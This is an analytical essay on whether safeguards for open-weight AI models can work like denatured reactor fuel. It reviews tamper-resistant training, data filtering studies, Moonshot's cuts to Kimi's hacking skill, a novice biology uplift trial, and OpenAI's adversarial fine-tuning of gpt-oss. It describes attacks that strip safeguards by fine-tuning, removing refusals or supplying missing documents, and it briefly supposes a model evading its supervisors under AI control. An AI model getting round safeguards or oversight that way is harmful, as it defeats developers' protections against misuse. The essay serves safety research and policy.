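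The developer's compute needs rise as well. TAR used 48,000 steps of simulated attack (750 × 64) to protect reliably against about 500 real ones, a ratio of nearly 100 to 1. PATCHER reuses attacks to improve this ratio. A large company could afford even TAR's ratio at today's attack lengths, but Tamirisa and colleagues expect their method to be difficult to apply to larger models, where every step takes more compute.

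Any estimate of the effort needed to remove a published safeguard is provisional. Testers can report only the easiest attack they have found, so later findings can lower the estimate but not raise it.

### Whether a breakable safeguard can still buy time

A safeguard could still do part of what denaturing was meant to do, even if an attacker with a larger budget can always defeat it. A larger budget can also defeat the denaturing of uranium, and the consultants valued it for the delay. Tamirisa and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for TAR, which they expect to raise an attacker's initial costs but say the attacker can eventually get around.

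Fine-tuning for 500 steps takes only hours, so most of the delay comes earlier, while attackers look for a method that works. Finding one may take skilled people weeks or months. A working method is the counterpart of the separation plant, which would have accounted for most of the delay in 1946. Once it has been found, anyone who reads about it can repeat the attack in an afternoon, and it may work on other models with the same defence.

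An attacker who removes the safeguards may also keep this secret, so outsiders would not know when the delay had ended. Anyone who wanted to use the delay, for instance to repair software flaws that the model could find, would have to start on the day of release without knowing whether the safeguards would last for days or a year.

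## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data work better?

TAR and PATCHER try to block access to dangerous knowledge that a model already has. A model trained on filtered data never learns that knowledge, so fine-tuning on unrelated text should recover very little of it. An attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

Filtering is the closest analogue to nuclear denaturing among the methods that change the model itself. Someone who receives a filtered model, like a country that buys low-enriched fuel, would have to do the remaining work themselves. However, a developer cannot apply filtering to an existing model, and correcting a mistake in the filter means paying for more training.

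### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of the idea. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered the text.

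The filter could work in two stages:

1. A language model read the 24,453 biology documents in WMDP's "forget" text and drew up a list of telling terms, such as "pathogen". A simple search then looked for these terms in every training document. About 91.6 per cent of the documents passed without further review.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents, which contained two or more of the terms, and estimated how likely each was to hold the unwanted knowledge. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled examples.

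The classifier used only about 0.83 per cent as much computing as the training itself, because most documents never reached it.

The strongest filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword search caught. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage, which used more instructive and specialised text. A milder version treated the main stage the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

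They also found a fault in the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing, so part of a model's score may reflect test technique rather than knowledge. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One kept 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

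The unfiltered model scored just over 50 per cent on the standard test, the level the researchers had aimed for. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the options. They did somewhat better on the stricter multiple-choice questions, where circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more effectively than filtering did.

Filtering caused no visible loss in subjects unrelated to biology. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of useful knowledge because these subjects overlap with WMDP, so the experiment can't show how much a filtered model could still help a nurse or a vaccine researcher. Those users lost the most when Li and colleagues applied RMU.

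### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same biology documents that had supplied the keywords. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the subject but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps when outsiders tested them, so the filtered models withstood more than ten times as many steps.

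Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless text had even less effect. The same amount of training on Wikipedia articles did not increase their knowledge of dangerous biology, whereas it quickly restored that knowledge in models protected by circuit breaking. A law firm that fine-tuned a filtered model on its contracts would be unlikely to restore knowledge of dangerous virology by accident.

One attack, which interfered with a filtered model's internal state as it ran, was surprisingly effective at raising the model's multiple-choice scores. It did not raise scores on the other version of the test, so the researchers suspect that it worked through a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered model made the attack less effective.

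The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology. They had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and added these to the final stage of training. The false documents seemed to slow later relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

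Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips, which would cost less than $140 even at $4 an hour per chip. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

They expect the data to cost more. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest a good collection for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. They add that nobody yet has a good understanding of how the effort put into such a collection affects the result.

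This is a more useful obstacle than a safeguard inside the weights. Picking out the right papers on weapons takes some of the expertise an attacker would want from the model, whereas removing a model's refusals takes no knowledge of biology. But only the first attacker faces this obstacle, since others can copy his data or his retrained model.

### Filtering words instead of whole documents

A filter that deletes whole documents also throws away useful text, and it can miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless page. A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps that occasionally appeared in its English training documents.

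Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities, so they tried instead to keep the models from learning medicine while preserving their competence in biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, they also replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

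The first comparison used models with 521 million weights, with between 3 and 50 per cent of all training tokens removed. When both approaches reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, filtering tokens reduced performance on biology less than filtering documents did.

They then trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The models also wrote answers to common health questions, and another AI model judged the filtered models' answers to be about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's.

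Rathi and Radford also found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. They were testing a common worry about filtering, that a model which knows nothing about a subject may not recognise the questions it should refuse.

Rathi and Radford's most striking result was a "7,000-fold slowdown". They measured how badly their largest filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated that an unfiltered model would do equally badly with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents produced only about a 30-fold slowdown.

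The slowdown also grew with the size of the model. Suppose that C is the computing spent on training and that the error on medical text follows a simple curve in each case:

unfiltered error = k × C^(−a)

filtered error = m × C^(−b)

Both errors fall as C rises, but b is smaller than a because the filtered model improves more slowly at medicine. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the ratio of computing gives

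slowdown = (m / k)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a).

Since b is smaller than a, the last exponent is positive, and the slowdown increases with C. On these curves, as long as b is above zero, a larger filtered model is better at medicine than a smaller filtered one, even though it falls further behind an unfiltered model of its own size.

Restoring the missing subject would take an attacker at most about as much computing as the original training, not 7,000 times as much, because he could train an equivalent model on unfiltered text. He could probably use much less by starting from the released weights, which already contain English, general science and much of the biology that medicine builds on. Like the enrichment level of reactor fuel, the 7,000-fold slowdown indicates how far the material is from being dangerous, but not how quickly a particular owner could make it so.

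A fine-tuning attack is better evidence for that. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering withstood such an attack about ten times as well as a leading unlearning method. This tenfold advantage roughly agrees with the result of O'Brien and colleagues and is far smaller than the factor of 7,000.

### Weaker results at Anthropic and in models of DNA

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got a smaller effect from filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

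At the setting they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues call this a reduction of 33 per cent because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33.

The model's scores in general knowledge, science, programming and prose did not fall significantly. They left resistance to fine-tuning to future work.

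They also found that a classifier can do well in testing and badly in use. Their most accurate one relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used a smaller classifier for the first pass. In one experiment, they then used Sonnet to check what the smaller one had flagged. Models trained on the resulting text had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers think this may be because they tested the classifiers on AI-written documents, which differ from real web pages.

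Several differences could explain why O'Brien and colleagues saw a larger effect. Their unfiltered model did much better on the subject, so its score could fall further, while Anthropic's scored less than nine points above chance. They also deleted more than 8 per cent of all documents, whereas Chen and colleagues chose a setting that left the other scores intact. Finally, O'Brien and colleagues had removed many questions from their test that a model could answer by guesswork.

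BioRiskEval, a set of tests from 2025, gives stronger reason for doubt. It measures how well models trained on genetic sequences instead of text can predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations and virulence. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, had left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. In some cases, fine-tuning quickly restored the excluded knowledge, and training on some viruses also improved predictions for others. Even before fine-tuning, a simple classifier could find useful information about viruses in a model's internal state.

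A likely reason is that genetic sequences share patterns, so a model can learn much of what it needs from organisms that the filter left in. Facts in text are often more arbitrary. For example, a model could not infer from general biology which mutations appeared in a particular laboratory experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, and poorly for broad tendencies such as toxic language.

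An attacker may also have much less work collecting and preparing data than someone assembling a course in weapons biology from scientific papers, because public databases hold large numbers of viral genomes in a standard format.

### Giving the model what it never learned

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because he can put the missing information in his request. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 summaries of biology papers. For each summary, they had an AI model write a question that an expert could answer from memory but others could answer only after reading the summary. The filtered models answered well when they could see the summaries.

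Adding circuit breaking prevented this. The combined model resisted supplied documents and fine-tuning when the researchers tried each alone, but no defence they tested withstood the two together. Fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, and the document then supplied the information the filter had kept out of the training data.

The same weakness can be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers. The company could give approved users a filtered model connected to a database of sensitive research, and everyone else the same model without the database.

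In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger for open-weight models, arguing that an attacker who could search for the information could read it himself, so the model would add little. That argument is reasonable if the model only repeats what a document says, but less convincing if it can compare hundreds of papers, plan an experiment and work out why the experiment failed.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since become more pessimistic. In autumn 2026, he said that he had relied too much on what the chatbots of 2025 could do, and worried that his work had been too optimistic about filtering. A capable assistant can still help someone who already has the relevant knowledge. O'Brien pointed out that he already knows how to program, yet gains a great deal from AI systems that run his experiments for him.

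O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work for a while but stop working as models improve. He thinks a lasting safeguard would have to prevent an open-weight model from learning a dangerous subject later, and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the facts. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and he regards it as a scientific problem that developers cannot solve by scaling up current methods.

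Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger does not contradict him. They measured what a model failed to learn from its training data, and their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights. A much larger model might have an even wider gap in its knowledge and still be better at filling it from a few documents. It might also be able to work out some of the missing facts from general chemistry and biology, while small models are too weak to do this.

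### What Moonshot measured before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers already use some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned it publicly, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Outsiders can therefore test such a model but cannot tell how thorough the filtering was.

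The Chinese company Moonshot went further in October 2026, when it announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed hacking material from the training data, kept general programming material, and compared the result with a similar model trained with the hacking material left in.

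*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises how Moonshot did this. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the middle stage of training and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model learns by attempting tasks, and it removed both. It then tested the model by giving it the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the finished program. The model had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

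The scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) come from Moonshot, and no independent group had checked them when the company announced the model.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

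The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. If these figures are right, Moonshot gave up only a small part of the improvement it had made since K3.

The experiment also tested a weaker form of filtering than *Deep Ignorance* did. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so anything K3 had already learned about hacking could remain in the weights. Hacking overlaps with the ordinary programming skills Moonshot wanted to keep. The comparison does not measure how quickly someone could train the missing skill back in.

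Moonshot argues in its defence that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is weak reassurance, because the companies that run those models can monitor users and block requests. The DeepSeek score is more relevant to someone who wants a model he can alter. By Moonshot's own figures, he could already get a slightly better one elsewhere, so even a perfect filter on K3.1 Pro would have done little to stop him.

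Moonshot published the weights on November 5, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Ordinary home computers cannot run it, which is probably a bigger obstacle for a lone attacker than the missing data. That obstacle remains even after someone else retrains the model and shares the result. A company or government could rent the necessary machines.

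## Which dangerous capabilities can be separated from useful ones?

Moonshot deleted hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data but kept general programming material, and most of the model's new hacking skill remained. A more thorough filter might not have helped much if hacking is largely programming used for a different purpose. Whether a developer can denature a model therefore depends on which capability it is trying to remove as well as on the method.

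Uranium was a favourable case because a bomb needs more highly enriched uranium than most power stations do. A supplier can therefore dilute it below the level a bomb needs, and most power stations can still use it.

Removing some knowledge or skill from an AI model blocks a dangerous task with little loss to ordinary users only if three conditions hold. The task must be impossible without it, ordinary users must be able to do without it, and attackers must not be able to get it easily elsewhere. An unpublished recipe for a weapon would meet all three conditions. Programming skill fails the second, because it is one of the main things people want from a model.

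### Biology and chemistry

Biology looks like the best candidate for removal, because some of the danger lies in specific facts that a model could not infer from general principles and that few customers ask about. But many related facts have ordinary uses. The biology questions in WMDP, which O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filter, include a category on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. One sample question is about which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something anyone developing a gene therapy would need to know.

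Researchers disagree about how much legitimate biology a filter has to remove. Anthropic decided against filtering as its answer to chemical and biological weapons, according to Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there. Deleting only the information directly related to such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Wei thought a larger effect would probably require deleting a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and Anthropic was not sure the lower risk would justify the loss to the life sciences.

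A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that Wei had left out what outsiders would need to judge this: how sophisticated the filter was, how much useful knowledge was lost along with the dangerous kind, and whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, replacing deleted documents with extra general biology material made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge. The filtered models showed no notable loss on high-school and college biology.

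That result is less reassuring for specialists than for students, because the tests left out virology and medical genetics. The strongest filter also deleted a lot of text that a classifier would have kept. In the final stage of training it removed 9.36 per cent of documents, compared with 4.96 per cent for the version with a classifier, so by the classifier's standard nearly half of those deletions were unnecessary:

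(9.36 − 4.96) / 9.36 ≈ 0.47.

Some of that text was probably ordinary medicine and public health. The more cautious filter that Chen and colleagues used at Anthropic preserved knowledge of other subjects but removed little dangerous knowledge. Both experiments are compatible with Wei's view that a filter must remove a broad range of text to work well, but neither measured how much less useful such a filter would make a model to a virologist.

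The *Deep Ignorance* researcher also suggested a way to avoid most of the loss of useful capability. A developer could train one model on filtered data for the general public, then train a copy on the material that was filtered out and give only registered scientists access to it. The general version might know as much biology as a first-year doctoral student. But the developer would have to keep control of the specialist version, so a country that wanted to do vaccine research on its own computers would have only the general one.

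Removing text from the training data also works better against known weapons than against new ones. Much of the knowledge about existing weapons is already written down, and a developer can try to remove those documents. There are no such documents for a weapon nobody has invented, and designing one takes much the same reasoning as designing a drug. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 separates the danger that a model helps someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon from the danger that it replaces the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons, but it concluded that the model could not replace the specialists.

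### A laboratory trial with novices

Deleting text about biology is most useful if written knowledge is what a would-be attacker lacks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers.

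The participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that gene therapists commonly use. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

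Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or might have more than doubled the success rate. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of people to finish the core sequence without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

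Both groups could look up published methods, so lack of access to written instructions cannot explain why more than nine in ten people in each group failed. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey tacit knowledge better than text can. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people rarely write down, such as how to keep cells free of contamination or judge their health by eye.

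But tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. Growing cells depends on it, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. Assembling DNA was much harder. It required choosing the right fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested wrong ones. A model that analyzed DNA sequences more accurately might have helped a good deal, but legitimate researchers also want that ability.

A filter would protect against a novice less than benchmark scores imply, because it removes facts he could look up but leaves the model's general ability to help when an experiment goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but stresses that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support such experts give. It has also seen considerable progress in models' ability to troubleshoot and write protocols.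 A filter might hinder a trained biologist more if he lacks only a few facts, but he is also better able to find them himself.

The trial does not establish how dangerous current models are, because it used models from mid-2025 and participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

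### Cybersecurity

Defenders and attackers search software for the same flaws. After finding one, a defender writes a repair, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. A developer might therefore try to keep a model's ability to find flaws while limiting its ability to exploit them.

The ability to find security flaws can be separated to some extent from the ability to exploit them. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The model came close to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, at finding flaws but remained well behind it at exploiting them. Opus 5 still improved substantially at cybersecurity overall, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability.

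Anthropic gave a similar account of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners because of its hacking skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this. The paper attributes the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

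The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) independently confirmed the skill, but not its origin. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The model also carried out a full 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

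AI models have improved at hacking and general programming at similar rates, which gives some support to the claim that their hacking skill grew out of general ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. For general software tasks, results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Similar rates would be expected if both skills rested on the same ability, but the skills could also have risen together because developers were spending more on training of every kind.

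Moonshot's figures suggest that both general ability and specialised training contribute. Despite the cuts to its security training, Kimi gained 47.7 points over its predecessor on the company's test, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained without the cuts.

Claude Opus 4.7 offers a stronger case for separation. In *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company says it experimented during training with reducing the model's hacking ability while improving the rest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes its cybersecurity skill as similar to Opus 4.6's. Its score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1 to 80.6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. So a developer may be able to keep one skill nearly unchanged for at least one release while others improve. But Anthropic keeps the weights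 of all these models private, so outsiders cannot test how quickly fine-tuning would restore the missing skill.

Limiting a model's ability to write exploits also hampers defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, but less certain progress in finding flaws. It attributes the model's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill with exploits, since a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real. Without one, a person has to check each report by hand. AISI has also used frontier models' attack skills for defence, by searching its own cloud systems for weaknesses (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*).

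### Persuasion, autonomous action and AI research

A developer who wanted to remove a model's ability to persuade would not know which texts to delete from its training data, because people argue, flatter and reassure in newspapers, sermons, novels and court judgments. A doctor who persuades a hesitant parent to have a child vaccinated may use the same techniques as someone spreading a false rumour about the vaccine. The rumour is harmful because of its content and purpose, which the developer cannot know when training the model.

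Removing harmful text from a model's training data does not always make the model safer. Maini and colleagues filtered toxic and otherwise harmful material out of the training data of small models. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, suspect that this applies to broad tendencies but not to scientific facts.

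Autonomous action means carrying out a long task without a person directing each step. The model has to make a plan, use software, notice its mistakes and try again. Developers teach much of this by having models attempt tasks, so there is no set of dangerous texts to leave out of the training data. Developers could skip this training, but customers pay for the skills it produces. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains over its predecessor were in programming, operating a computer and long pieces of office work. An influence campaign run entirely by AI would need the same ability to keep working through a long task. In Anthropic's tests, a version of Opus 5 without safeguards was still well short of running such a campaign by itself, but further commercial progress may well change that.

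A developer could identify the AI research literature and remove it from a model's training data. But AI research consists mostly of programming, mathematics, statistics and experimentation, which all have many other uses. A model that had never seen a paper on training language models could still read one supplied by a user, as the filtered biology models did with summaries of papers.

AI control, the study of how to supervise a model that might be working against its developers, may be one small exception. Wei would not rule out deleting papers on it. Few customers need to know about the subject, and a model without information about how its supervisors work might be less able to evade them, though it could still act on its own.

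### When a few catastrophic uses dominate the risk

None of this matters much if most of the danger comes from one or two subjects that a developer can remove. The consultants of 1946 wanted to prevent atomic explosions and did not require reactor fuel to be harmless in other ways. If an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any other misuse of AI, a safeguard against that alone could be worth more than partial protection against everything.

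A model's expected harm is the probability of each dangerous use multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all such uses. Suppose that biological attacks account for 90 of every 100 units of expected harm. A filter that halved that risk would remove 45 units, while a perfect safeguard against every other misuse would remove only 10. *Deep Ignorance* adds that the benefits of the relevant biological knowledge may be concentrated too. If only a few scientists need it, while the risk comes from the general public, most users would lose little if a model lacked it.

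This is a good argument for filtering, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. If biology accounted for 30 units instead of 90, the same filter would remove only 15. The argument also assumes that a narrow filter works, but in Wei's experience, deleting only weapons information changed little. A broader filter is more effective but less selective, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable uses usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit.

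The ratings below describe how much of each capability a developer could remove without losing the useful ones related to it. The ratings for persuasion, autonomous action and AI research are based more on argument than on experiment.

| Subject | Separable? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about known biological weapons | Partly | A broad filter brought scores near chance in the models of O'Brien and colleagues, but they did not measure the loss to virology. Wei reports that a narrow filter did little. |
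| Practical help in a biology laboratory | Hardly | In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI users got further but did not finish more often. The useful help was with techniques that legitimate laboratories also use. |
| Chemistry | Unclear | Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn it because they feared losing too much general ability. Wei expects that an effective filter would have to be broad. |
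| Finding software flaws | Hardly | Defenders and attackers make the same search. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 without training on cybersecurity tasks. |
| Exploiting software flaws | Partly | Opus 5 stayed well behind Mythos 5, but Moonshot's cuts left about five-sixths of Kimi's gain. Epoch AI notes that exploits help to confirm flaws. |
| Persuasion | No | Honest and dishonest persuasion use the same techniques, which occur in almost every kind of writing. |
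| Autonomous action | No | Models learn it largely by practising tasks, and Anthropic reports some of Opus 5's largest gains in the long tasks that customers want done. |
| AI research | Hardly | It relies on programming, mathematics and experiment. Papers on AI control may be a removable exception. |

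## Does releasing only weaker models keep shared AI harmless?

The consultants of 1946 also considered a reactor safe if it held too little fuel for a bomb, even if the fuel was not denatured. Capability-limited release applies a similar idea to AI. The developer shares a model only if the whole model is too weak to be dangerous, and removes nothing from it. This avoids the main weakness of unlearning, because the weights hold no hidden ability for an attacker to uncover, and he has to make the model more capable than it was.

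An inspector can weigh reactor fuel and compare the result with the smallest amount that would explode, but a developer has only test scores, and a low score may just mean that the testers didn't find everything the model can do. Weaker models can also be combined, as small amounts of fuel can. The regulators who stopped counting HALEU thought it implausible that thieves would rob several research reactors at once, but anyone with a model's weights can run thousands of copies and give them tools and further training.

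### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

To judge whether a model is weak enough, a developer has to set a threshold, train a copy to be dangerous as an attacker would, and compare the result with what people can already get. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker will retrain it.

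The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat, beyond the help they could get elsewhere. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

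They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general science questions. They then trained it separately for two kinds of harm:

- For biology, the model practised with a web browser on expert questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model, OpenAI's o3, had inserted errors for it to find.
- For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

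The biology training worked fairly well. The retrained model beat the expert baseline on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below o3 on the other three. In further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model, with browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

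The cybersecurity training raised scores on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, not because it lacked security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open models but would not significantly advance it, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had not retrained the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try adding back the documents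 OpenAI had filtered out.

That filtering had no visible effect in their comparison. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. Halving the data is much milder than the near-total deletion in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results are compatible.

The test is still much better than counting refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates the two most important techniques for open-weight releases as curating the training data and auditing with full access to the model, including hostile fine-tuning.

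### Judging a model only against other open models

OpenAI gave particular weight to marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of what people can already get. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally capable one for free.

If every developer reasons this way, small increases in capability can add up. Suppose each developer may publish a model that can handle tasks 5 per cent longer than the best existing open model can. After 15 releases, open models could handle tasks about twice as long (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem with their own method, and say developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of small steps could take open models to High or beyond.

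In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against "a moving target", under internal rules and without external oversight. This is slightly unfair because SecureBio helped with some of the tests, but OpenAI set the threshold and made the decision. They add that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Their longer report, *Beyond the Binary*, points out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. Doing so also raises the baseline for every developer that looks only at marginal risk, so the least careful company effectively sets their standard.

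### How a weak model gets stronger after release

An absolute limit avoids this problem but has to account for what people do to a model once they have it. The gpt-oss experiments tested several ways of making a model stronger, and the gains varied widely.

Web browsing helped a great deal in biology, where it and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement. A browser supplies facts that a developer may have left out of the training data, much as the summaries did for the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. Browsing was nearly useless in cybersecurity. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4 per cent of the time. So a search tool seems to help a model that lacks information more than one that lacks skill.

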